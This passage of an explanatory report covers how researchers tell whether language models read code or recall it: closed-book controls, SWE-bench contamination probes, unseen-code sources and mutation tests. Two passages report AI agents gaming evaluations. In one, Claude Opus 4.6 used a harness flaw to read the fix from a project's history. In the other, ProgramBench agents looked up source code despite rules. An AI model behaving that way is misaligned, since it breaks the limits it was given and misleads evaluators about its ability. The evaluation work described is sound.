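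The other three models did the same, with closed-book specificity between 3.54 and 3.82 and accuracy between 2.43 and 3.28. Some of this must be real knowledge, since these projects have been public for years, but some may be invented. The grader's instructions were to check whether an answer referred to specific files or functions, not whether they existed, so a plausible made-up path could have earned marks.

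With the code available, specificity rose to nearly 5 for every model. A vague answer can therefore count against a model that had the code, but a specific one is only weak evidence in its favour. Anyone judging a demonstration should open the file the model names and check that it contains what the model described. Even a correct reference could come from memory if the project is well known.

Removing specificity from the score barely changes the reading gain. For Claude on the documentation questions, the gain rises from 0.191 to 0.195. The closed-book score falls from 0.682 to 0.618, so including specificity had made the model look better informed than it was.

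The figures are approximate for several other reasons. A single model graded everything, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare its marks with human ones. Marking every answer too high by the same amount would not change the gain, which is a difference between two scores, but marking confident guesses especially high would make the gain look too small. No person checked the questions and reference answers. The automatic check found minor discrepancies in 61.6% of the answers, which stayed in the benchmark. Claude wrote the reference answers and was also one of the models tested, although DeepSeek matched it on the code-only questions without that advantage.

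The identifiers also stayed in place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a function called `validate_email_format`, whose purpose is clear from its name. The code-only scores therefore measure how well the models handle undocumented code with helpful names, but not how much the models worked out from the instructions themselves.

### Dropping questions that a model can answer blind

Zhang and colleagues kept famous projects in their test and measured how much the models already knew about them. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that knowledge from the test, because models often did almost as well on earlier benchmarks without the code as with it.

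They sorted about 1.7 million bug reports and requests from 3,468 Python projects into 48 topics, then chose 26 projects that covered all the topics. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, drafted questions and reference answers, and human annotators explored the code independently to correct them.

To find the questions that needed no code, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one without access to the project. A model judge scored the answers. Some models score higher than others in general, so Lyu and colleagues converted each score into a number of standard deviations above or below that model's average:

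z = (model's score on the question − model's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the model's scores

difficulty = −(average z across the three models)

If the three models scored 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations above their averages on a question, its difficulty would be −1.0. Lyu and colleagues discarded low-difficulty questions, and the finished benchmark has 260 questions.

They then scored 11 models with and without access to the projects. The judge gave each answer between 1 and 10 for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, so totals could run from 5 to 50. These are the results for six of the models:

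| Model | Total without code | Total with code | Reading gain | Correctness without code | Correctness with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.69 | 40.67 | 12.98 | 3.34 | 7.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.48 | 39.46 | 13.98 | 2.51 | 7.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.55 | 38.69 | 11.14 | 3.19 | 6.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.74 | 38.47 | 9.73 | 3.42 | 6.86 |
| GPT-4o | 26.58 | 33.08 | 6.50 | 3.08 | 5.59 |
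| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.32 | 23.73 | −0.59 | 2.34 | 2.84 |

The totals without code look high for questions that were supposed to need it. Most of those points came from style. Claude's 27.69 includes 8.65 for relevance and 8.12 for clarity, and neither mark rose much when Claude could see the code, while its correctness mark more than doubled. Calculating the reading gain separately for correctness keeps fluent but wrong answers from inflating the closed-book score.

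A low closed-book score does not guarantee a gain from reading the code. Llama 3.3 had a low closed-book score and improved little after exploring the projects, which Lyu and colleagues attribute partly to poor use of the search tools. In tests like these, the gain depends on finding the right code as well as understanding it. A demonstration of reading alone can avoid this problem by putting the relevant code in the prompt.

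The filter has two weaknesses. First, three of the models in the table were also used to choose the questions, which lowers their closed-book scores and raises their gains. The effect was probably modest, since DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 were not used in the filtering and also scored poorly on correctness without the code. Second, the 26 "little-known" projects include Sphinx, xarray and seaborn, which are also among Zhang and colleagues' ten famous ones.

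### Finding the faulty file from a bug report

A closed-book control tests whether a model can answer a particular question without seeing the code. Other probes look for signs that a particular piece of code was in the model's training data. Most published probes of this second kind concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers checked in 2024. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that someone posted on a project's public page.

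Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name a file that the real fix had changed. OpenAI's o3 succeeded for 76% of the issues.

That figure means little by itself, because an issue may contain clues. About 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy without those issues. They also ran the test on three comparison sets: other issues from SWE-bench, newer issues from the same projects, and issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

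| Issues | Number | o3, all issues | o3, file not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remembered both particular issues and the layout of the SWE-bench projects. The gap between 76% and 59% is too large to be chance, but memory may not explain all of it. The engineers who selected SWE-bench Verified removed issues with vague descriptions, so the remaining ones may be easier to locate. Comparing the unscreened SWE-bench issues with the newer issues is fairer, and that gap is 10 points.

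The results for the seven other projects are harder to interpret. A project with more files offers more wrong answers, and some projects have more predictable file names than others. But o3 still found the file in 47% of cases where the issue did not mention it. Models evidently know a good deal about the layout of popular software, whether or not it appears in a benchmark. (The abstract gives 53% as the highest accuracy outside SWE-bench, but the paper's chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

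This probe can give a false alarm when the issue is clear enough for the model to guess the file. It can also miss exposure, because a model may know a function well without knowing which file contains it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, made the probe more sensitive. Human experts broke each issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from general to specific. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced any correct detail that was not yet in the prompt. Each of the four models tested, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, showed some sign of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and on more than 18% it recalled the actual fix or details of its tests. The 65% includes cases in which the model named only an affected file or function, which it could sometimes have worked out from the issue, but the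 18% is harder to explain by such inference.

### Asking the model to reproduce the code

Liang and colleagues also deleted from each file the functions that the fix had changed. They gave the model the rest of the file, the issue and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appeared in the real one.

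For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the seven other projects. Any two competent versions of a function will share some text, so the comparison sets are essential here too. A low overlap is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can reproduce a memorised function's behaviour in different words.

Liang and colleagues then compared the model's version with the code before and after the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude's version was closer to the fixed code, by 6.2 percentage points. On newer issues, it was slightly closer to the faulty code. Training data could have contained the faulty version of the functions in these newer issues but probably not the later fix, so recall would produce this pattern. A model that was just good at fixing bugs should have been closer to the fixed code in both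 sets.

A third test showed models only the lines just before a change and asked them to continue. Models reproduced at least one changed section exactly in between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. Liang and colleagues report this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so there is no baseline for how often a model would match by guessing, as it might when a fix changes a single predictable line.

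### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had organised the selection of SWE-bench Verified, but it stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tasks as the reasons. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved reliably and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions.

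To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had access to the task and its solution. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each one. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. One model judge rated how much new, specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

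All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI describes several kinds of recalled detail:

- GPT-5.2 had only a task number and part of the description, which said that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and wrote the exact condition from the fix. That condition also checks for a missing password, which the prompt had not mentioned.
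- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method in the astronomy library Astropy. It quoted the four lines of code that the fix removed, along with the comment above them, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash had only a task number. It gave details of the problem, the new text pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.
- While solving a different Django task in the normal way, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning a parameter called `edit_only` and roughly which version had introduced it. The tests required this parameter, but the task description did not clearly ask for it.

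Some of these details are stronger evidence than others. A capable programmer could guess that a function should stop early when there is no username, but no one could guess the line numbers from a task number. Claude's quotation is good evidence that it had seen the Astropy code, but not that it had seen the benchmark, because the removed lines had been part of a public project. This distinction hardly matters to someone planning a demonstration of code explanation, since the model could recall an explanation from either source.

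The `edit_only` example is especially relevant because nobody was trying to extract what the model knew. OpenAI traced the knowledge to Django's release notes, which publicly summarize the changes in each version. A model can therefore learn how code behaves from text that contains none of the code.

OpenAI did not say what share of the tasks was contaminated, so its examples show that recall happens but not how often. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, none involving a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken, a problem separate from contamination.

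### Searching the training data

Researchers can search the training data of a few open models, such as OLMo 3 and Pythia. This is the most direct probe, but a search for exact matches would miss most of the reworded near-duplicates that Meeus and colleagues found.

For most leading models, a tester can only check whether the code was available to the developer. *AgentSeal*, a forum post by the makers of an auditing tool, describes such a check for SWE-bench Pro. The tool searches public code and indexes that resemble training data for the benchmark's tasks, fixes and tests. Its makers stress that a match shows the material was available but does not prove that any model memorised it. Finding no match is weak evidence that the material was unavailable, because a search may not cover everything a developer collected.

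### When a probe finds nothing

A model may fail a probe even if it trained on the code. Its developer may have trained it not to recite long passages, or the prompt may lack the detail needed to trigger recall. Asking once is a much weaker test than OpenAI's, in which the questioner had the solution and 15 turns to try several ways of asking.

Where code came from can matter more than the result of a probe when judging whether a model trained on it. Suppose a probe detects 60% of the code a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the code it did not. If a file had an even chance of being in the training data, a negative result lowers that chance from 50% to about 30%. For a file from a famous public project, the chance might start at 95%, and a negative result would lower it only to about 89%.

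For a demonstration, it is more useful to run the closed-book control on the exact questions the audience will see. The tester can repeat the control with more help each time, adding the project name, then the file path, then the function's opening line, but never its body. If the model answers correctly in any of these versions, it did not need the rest of the code. The safest estimate of how much the model gains from reading the code is its score with the code minus its highest closed-book score.

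## Choosing code the model has not seen

If a model can answer most of the questions without the code, the presenter needs different code. The obvious choice is code that was not public when the developer collected the training data. The model cannot have memorized that code, though it may well have learned the ideas in it elsewhere.

### New text and new ideas

If a programmer writes a cache today, no existing model has trained on that file. A cache stores recently used items so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. When it fills up, the standard policy is to remove the item that has gone unused for longest. Many tutorials explain this, so a model can explain the new file about as easily as an old one.

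It helps to ask what exactly is new: the wording, the program, the combination of ideas, or a rule that the program follows. Each of these four functions chooses an item to discard from a cache, and `t` holds the time at which the program last used each item:

```python
from collections import Counter

t = {"a": 3, "b": 5, "c": 9, "d": 12, "e": 14}
owner = {"a": "Ann", "b": "Ann", "c": "Bo", "d": "Bo", "e": "Bo"}

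def drop1(t):                      # new wording
    return min(t, key=t.get)

def drop2(t, keep):                # new program
    return min((k for k in t if k not in keep), key=t.get)

def drop3(t, owner):               # new combination
    held = Counter(owner[k] for k in t)
    return min(t, key=lambda k: (-held[owner[k]], t[k]))

def drop4(t):                      # new rule
    order = sorted(t, key=t.get)
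    return order[sum(t.values()) % len(order)]
```

| Level | What the function does | Discards | What a model could recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Picks the least recently used item | `a` | The whole explanation |
| Program | Does the same, but spares the items in `keep` (here, `a`) | `b` | The main idea, but not this exact function |
| Combination | Finds the owner with the most items and picks that owner's least recently used one | `c` | Each idea, but probably not how they interact |
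| Rule | Adds up all the times, divides by the number of items and uses the remainder as a position in the list | `d` | How Python works, and little else |

In the last function, the times add up to 43. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, and Python counts positions from 0, so the function discards the fourth item. A model that relied on the usual description of caches would answer `a` every time.

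The made-up rule is new but needs only sorting, addition and division, so a model that reads the code should get it right. This makes the rule suitable for a demonstration. The levels are a matter of judgement, however, and nobody can rule out that someone has published a cache like `drop3`, so the closed-book control is still necessary.

### Where to find unfamiliar programs

A tester who wants to stay with ordinary programming languages has six main sources:

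| Source | Advantage | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code published after training ended | Free, and easy to date | The tester must keep replacing it | Old code or old ideas may carry a new date |
| Code commissioned for the test | The author can choose what is new | Skilled people's time | Authors reuse familiar ideas, and publication spoils the code for later models |
| Machine-generated programs | A fresh supply for every test | Checking that the programs run and make sense | They can be unrealistic, or close to what the generator trained on |
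| Little-known public projects | Realistic and plentiful | Screening for exposure | Models may have trained on them anyway |
| Private code | No public copy | Permission and confidentiality | It can leak, or be harder for unrelated reasons |
| Compiled programs with unpublished source | Anyone with the program can check its behaviour | Recovering readable code, where the licence allows it | The program's behaviour may be well known |

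Most of these sources guarantee only new wording or a new program. A tester who wants a new combination or rule has to look for one in the code or ask someone to write one.

### Code published after training ended

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) used these dates to look for contamination. They collected 511 problems from programming contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each contest. They could compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. If the problems are equally hard, a model that relies on general skill should do about equally well on both.

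Some models did worse on the later problems. A 33-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of those published afterwards. GPT-4o's scores on LeetCode problems also fell starting in November 2023, its official cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop.

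LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a single month's score is not very reliable. But DeepSeek's drop is too large to dismiss, and its researchers had acknowledged that the training data might include LeetCode problems. On AtCoder problems, all the models' scores were fairly steady. A model can therefore be heavily exposed to one website's problems and show no sign of it on another's, so a test that draws on a single source may miss the exposure.

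DeepSeek's drop also appeared in a task that involved reading code. Jain and colleagues showed the models correct LeetCode solutions that people had submitted and asked what each program would return for a given input. Having seen a problem before evidently still helps a model when it is shown the code.

One weakness of the time-window method is that contest problems draw on a common stock of algorithms. A problem published yesterday may need only binary search with an unusual story attached, so even a new program can use a familiar algorithm.

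When a developer had not published a training cutoff, Jain and colleagues used the model's release date. This is cautious, because training data cannot postdate the release, but a developer may later update a model under the same name. The code's date can also mislead, because a file that changed last week may consist mostly of ten-year-old code, and a project may have existed elsewhere before moving to its current home. For a demonstration, the tester should find out when someone first published the particular function, which the project's history often shows.

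Any set of problems that is new to current models can end up in the training data of later ones. The newest problem in the original LiveCodeBench dates from May 2024, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen all 511 problems.

### Code written for the test

Commissioning new code gives the tester more control. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Cohere commissioned Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a set of 161 short programming problems. LBPP has the same format as two older sets, HumanEval and MBPP, which developers had used for years to advertise their models.

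People with experience of competitive programming wrote all the new problems. They could start from scratch or take inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online, but could not copy an exercise from the web or from a language model. They had to cite any sources of inspiration, and reviewers checked that the new problem did not match them. Reviewers also searched the web for each problem and checked that it was original, hard and unambiguous. They rejected about a third of the suggested problems.

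One of the finished problems asks for a function that takes another function, runs it and reports how many times that function called itself. Counting and recursion are standard topics, but this problem combines them in an uncommon way, and none of the models tested solved it.

Matton and colleagues also checked for overlap with two large collections of synthetic training problems. They converted each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found its nearest neighbours in the collections. LBPP problems were less similar to both collections than HumanEval problems, most of which had a close match in one of them. When Cohere added that collection to a model's training data, the model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP but did not change on LBPP.

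| Model | HumanEval | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 53% |

These drops do not measure contamination, because the authors were told to write problems that a strong Cohere model could not solve. Any model would probably find such problems harder, whatever it had trained on. The changes in ranking are more informative. Mistral Large had the highest HumanEval score of the 28 models but came fifth on LBPP, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third to first. Harder problems alone could change the ranking a little, but overfitting to the older tests would also change it.

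Cohere published LBPP in July 2024, knowing that this would let the problems leak. HumanEval's problems have already leaked widely. Matton and colleagues searched the public code on GitHub and found every one of them at least 43 times. They also note that the number of short, self-contained problems is limited, and that synthetic training data may already cover most of them. A commissioned program of ten lines is therefore more likely to resemble code the model has seen than one of several hundred.

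Larger commissioned tasks are more expensive. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked engineers to write change requests for software projects they knew well, along with solutions that had to stay unpublished. The engineers could not reuse a bug that anyone had already fixed in public. They could use AI to set up the test environment, but not to think of the task or write the solution. This rule is sensible for any commissioned code, because a program that a language model invents is likely to resemble its training data. Thirty-nine engineers took part, but after checks and selection the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them.

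Of the 100 tasks in Vrdoljak and colleagues' paper, 98 are changes to public projects with no private code added. The changes are new, but the surrounding code may be familiar to the models, even though the paper's subtitle refers to "unfamiliar codebases". Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the tasks because current models found them difficult, and the typical solution changed 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 still earned 67.3% of the available credit, and GPT-6 Astra earned 63.7%. The models could not have earned those scores by recalling stored fixes, though knowledge of the projects could have helped. They were not reliable, however, and on 80 of the tasks, none of the seven models tested earned full credit in all five attempts.

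Demonstrating code explanation takes much less work. One experienced programmer can write a 50-line function with a made-up rule in an afternoon, run it on a few inputs to find the correct answers, and keep it off the internet until the demonstration.

Generating programs automatically takes even less work. A short script can assemble random but valid combinations of loops, conditions and arithmetic, and running them shows what they output. Because these programs have no purpose, they can test whether a model can work out what code does, but not whether it can say what code is for. Programs from a fuzzer, a tool that produces unusual inputs in bulk, are an extreme version of the same approach.

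### Little-known public projects

Millions of obscure projects offer realistic code, but a model developer that collects public code in bulk will collect many of them too. Fewer tutorials and forum answers discuss these projects, which reduces the model's exposure to them but doesn't eliminate it.

*SWE-QA-Pro* tries to deal with this by filtering out questions that models could answer without seeing the code. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) screens the projects themselves. For each candidate project, it took 20 snippets of code, asked models to continue them, and compared the next 50 tokens with the real code. It set a limit of 20% on the share of suspicious snippets. Even the cleanest projects, such as the Java testing tool JUnit, reached 10%, which the paper attributes to patterns common in public code, such as standard settings. JUnit's low rate also shows that a widely used project can pass this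 kind of screen.

It is hard to tell how much a project's fame affects a model's answers. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 questions about each of 15 public Python projects. Twelve of the projects came from SWE-bench and three from SWE-bench-Live, a newer set intended to reduce contamination. Six models answered the questions using OpenHands, software that let them search the projects, and a model judge scored each answer out of 100.

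The six models averaged 68.59 on the twelve SWE-bench projects and 64.98 on the three newer ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that this gap of 3.61 points may reflect less data leakage in the newer projects. Every model scored lower on the newer projects, by between 2.2 and 6.7 points, so no single model accounts for the gap.

The 3.6-point gap between the familiar and newer projects could easily come from the choice of projects. The twelve familiar projects had averages ranging from 62.01 for the code checker Pylint to 75.42 for the web framework Flask, with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. All three newer projects scored above Pylint, and four other familiar projects scored within about a point of the newer group's average. Groups of three and twelve drawn at random from the same pool would often differ by that much. Even if a project's fame affects its score, Pylint's low score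 shows that difficulty can matter more.

A closed-book score for each group would help separate the two explanations. If familiarity caused the gap, the models should score higher on the SWE-bench projects before seeing any code. If the newer projects were just harder to understand, the closed-book scores could be similar for both groups, and showing the code could raise the scores less for the newer projects.

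### Private code beside public code

Code that a company has never published looks like the best choice. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* allows a comparison with public code, because it has a public set of 731 tasks and a private set of 276 tasks from 18 codebases supplied by start-ups. The public projects have licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. Scale Labs hoped these licences would discourage model developers from training on the code.

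When Scale Labs first tested the two sets, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied the private results as they stood in September 2026. For these four models, Scale Labs used the same harness on both sets, meaning the software that lets a model search, edit and run code:

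| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

Sampling error could explain the difference for Claude but probably not for the others. Morph also lists much larger drops for some older models, but those comparisons are unreliable. GPT-5's public score has risen from 23.1% to 41.8% since the launch, while its private score is still 14.9%. Scale Labs seems to have repeated only the public test with more generous settings, so the apparent 27-point drop is weak evidence of familiarity with the public code.

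Even the drops in the table may have other causes. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) compares a public set of bug reports with a company's own. The company's reports were shorter, averaging 94 words against 164, and less detailed, and the fixes required larger code changes. Models would probably do worse on such tasks even if they had trained on neither set. OpenAI also found that many of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If the private set has a different share of broken tasks, the scores will differ for that reason too.

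A fairer test would compare public tasks with private ones that match them in everything but exposure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the quantity to measure:

inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on a matched control

The strongest control is a private mirror, a second set built by the same procedure as the public one but never released. Building one is expensive. SWE-bench Pro's private set is not a mirror because it comes from start-ups' products, which can differ from open-source projects in many ways.

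The private scores are more useful on their own than as part of a comparison. Muse Spark 1.1 solved more than half of the tasks in codebases that were not on the public internet. Each solution required finding the relevant code and changing it so that new tests passed and existing ones still did. This is good evidence that a current model can work with code it has not seen.

An agent may also find the answer during the test. According to Morph, someone reported in March 2026 that the SWE-bench Pro harness gave agents access to each project's full history, including the fix. Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this access in 21 of 100 sampled tasks. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale Labs has not said which version of the harness produced its scores. Anyone who demonstrates a model on a repository should first remove the project's history and any later copy of the code.

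### How private code leaks

Private code protects a test only as long as it stays out of training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tests models on its own benchmark, CursorBench. The benchmark's tasks include questions about understanding a codebase, and Epoch AI, a research group, describes the tasks as ambiguous and spread over several files. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor took tasks from its internal code to reduce the risk of contamination and refreshed them every two or three months.

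In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the model had an advantage on CursorBench because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase was "accidentally included in training". Cursor said the exact effect was unclear, left the benchmark out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the training data for future models. Cursor has since moved to CursorBench 4.1.

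The disclosure does not say that the test answers were in the snapshot, and refreshing the tasks may have kept many of them new. But the model could have learned the layout, names and conventions of the surrounding code, so the codebase would no longer have been unfamiliar. The leak was discovered because the company that owned the code had also helped train the model, and an outside customer whose code entered training by mistake might never find out.

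Code can also leave a company through the tools its programmers use. In the same month, users discovered that xAI's command-line coding tool could upload the whole directory they ran it in. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user whose passwords and private documents were uploaded, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that the uploads included codebases and their histories. xAI disabled the feature, and Elon Musk said the company would delete the data. Neither report shows that any of this code was used to train a model.

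Testing a model can leak the code into its training data. Matton and colleagues note that a company that serves a model online receives the questions testers send, and may later train on a sample of what users typed. A presenter who rehearses with an online model should read its data terms and turn off any setting that allows training on conversations. It also helps to ask the code's owner whether programmers have already used AI tools on it.

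### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A tester can hide a program's source code completely by providing only the compiled version, which contains the instructions a computer runs directly. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 open-source projects, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. They gave AI agents each compiled program and its user documentation, and asked them to write a new program that behaved the same way. The agents could run the original as often as they liked but could not open its file or use the internet.

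Yang and colleagues checked the results with nearly 249,000 automated tests. None of the nine models fully reproduced any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Of the 1,800 attempts by all nine models, 207 passed at least 75% of the tests, and 88 programs had at least one such attempt. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably measure how much of a program works. Their results date from May 2026, and developers have since released considerably stronger models.

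All 200 projects are public, so the models could have trained on their source code. The instructions, reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), tell an agent to work "from behavioral observation alone" even if it recognises the program. This instruction can't make a model forget code it has trained on, so the question is how much memory helped.

The more successful copies were shorter and had fewer files than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files. Across all attempts, the models used the original programming language only half the time. These differences make word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model can also recall what code does and write it differently.

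Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and required a different language from the original. If the models had been reproducing memorized source code, their scores should have fallen. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. So recall does not seem to explain the results in general. It may have helped the two Claude models, though they may just be weaker in the other languages.

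Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces 50 new tasks of the same kind, argues that a model trained on a program's source cannot necessarily retrieve that source from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" may fail when a question starts from B. The argument is reasonable, and the low rates of functional memorisation that Meeus and colleagues found also suggest that models cannot reproduce most of the code they trained on. But the argument applies less well to famous software, because a model that could not reproduce a line of SQLite's source might still have learned a great deal about how SQLite behaves from manuals and forum answers.

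When the agents had internet access, many looked up the source despite the rules. A panel of model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models in that experiment, mostly for this reason. In a live demonstration, disconnecting the model from the internet is safer than telling it not to search.

ProgramBench shows that agents can work out much of a program's behaviour by experiment. The agents never saw any source code, so this is only indirect evidence about explaining code. A more direct test could use a decompiler such as Ghidra, which turns a compiled program into approximate source code. The tester would then ask the model to explain that code. Its text would be new even if the original were public, although the structure of a well-known algorithm might still be recognisable.

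Commercial video games are one source of compiled programs whose code was never public. If a model rebuilds a game's source code, software can check the result against the original game. A success would be strong evidence that the model can handle code it has not seen, as long as no one had published a reconstruction of that game before the model's training ended. Fans have published reconstructions of some well-known games, so a tester should check for one before using a well-known game.

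## Editing familiar code and checking whether the explanation changes

A model can explain famous code from memory, which makes it hard to tell whether the model read the code, but a small edit makes the code's familiarity useful. If a presenter changes one line of merge sort so that it no longer works in the usual way, a model that relies on memory will wrongly describe the usual version, while one that reads the code can still explain it correctly.

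A behaviour-changing edit is a small change after which a program does something different. Software testers call it a mutation and use it to check their own tests, by planting a fault in a working program and seeing whether any test fails. An evaluator can check explanations in much the same way:

1. Choose well-known code and ask the model to explain it.
2. Make one behaviour-changing edit, and run both versions to confirm that they behave differently.
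3. Ask for an explanation of the edited version in a fresh session, so that the model can't compare it with the original or repeat its first answer.
4. Check whether the new explanation describes what the edited code does.

The better a model knows the original, the more strongly its memory points to the wrong answer. On a question about the edited part, a model that relies on recall should drop from the 90% pass rate assumed earlier to close to zero, while a model that reads the code should do about as well as before. Variants that tutorials already cover, such as descending merge sort, are still unsuitable.

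Running both versions matters because some edits don't change what the code does. In the `merge_sort` function shown earlier, the loop continues while `i < len(left)`. Replacing `<` with `!=` makes no difference, because `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one at a time, so it can't skip past the end. A model that gave the same explanation for both versions would be right.

Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, used such edits in an early test of whether models read code. They made 2,400 edits to short programs in six languages, each time changing an arithmetic operator, a comparison or a constant, or deleting a line. They then showed models the edited code with a description of the original program and asked whether the two matched. GPT-4 detected 81.5% to 90.3% of the edits, depending on the type of edit, and GPT-3.5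 detected 20.7% to 51.3%.

Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average from 33.0% to 85.2%. The correct answer in that example was that the code did not match, as it was for every edited program, so some of the gain may have come from the model giving that answer more readily. The test also gave the model a description of what the code was supposed to do, unlike an ordinary request for an explanation.

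### Two edits that GPT-4 missed

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining LLMs Ability to Summarize Code Through Mutation-Analysis*, asked for explanations instead. One of their programs contained a heap, which arranges items in a list so that the smallest always comes first. They edited the function that returns the smallest item (the comment below was not in the code that the model saw):

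```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]    # the original had self.heap[0]
```

In Python, position -1 is the last item in a list. If the heap contains `[2, 5, 3]`, the original function returns 2 and the edited one returns 3. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element.

In another program, Khatib and colleagues deleted a `j += 1` line from merge sort, which moves the program to the next item in the right half of the list. GPT-4's explanation still said that the code increased the index.

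Without `j += 1`, the `merge_sort` function shown earlier would still sort `[1, 2]`, because that input never requires it to move along the right half. Given `[2, 1]`, it would keep appending 1 to the result until the computer ran out of memory.

Both explanations match the standard account of the algorithm instead of the code in the prompt, as recall would produce. The `get_min` result is ambiguous, though, because the name also suggests the wrong answer, and a model could have relied on it without recalling anything about heaps.

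### How often the explanations changed

Khatib and colleagues used three kinds of edit:

| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Removes, repeats or moves a line | Delete `j += 1` from merge sort |
| Value | Changes a constant or a parameter | Return `heap[-1]` instead of `heap[0]` |
| Decision | Changes an arithmetic or logical operator | Multiply a hash table's size by its capacity instead of dividing |

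The researchers started with 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had largely written, and made 27 edits to each. They used three kinds of edit at the beginning, middle and end of the program, with three examples of each combination. GPT-4 then explained every version in plain English.

Two of the researchers compared each pair of explanations, before and after the edit. They counted an edit as tracked if the two explanations showed what had changed. They agreed on 96.6% of the 324 cases and settled the rest by discussion.

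| Program | Edits | Tracked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single function | 81 | 76.5% |
| Single class | 81 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 81 | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multithreading | 81 | 17.3% |

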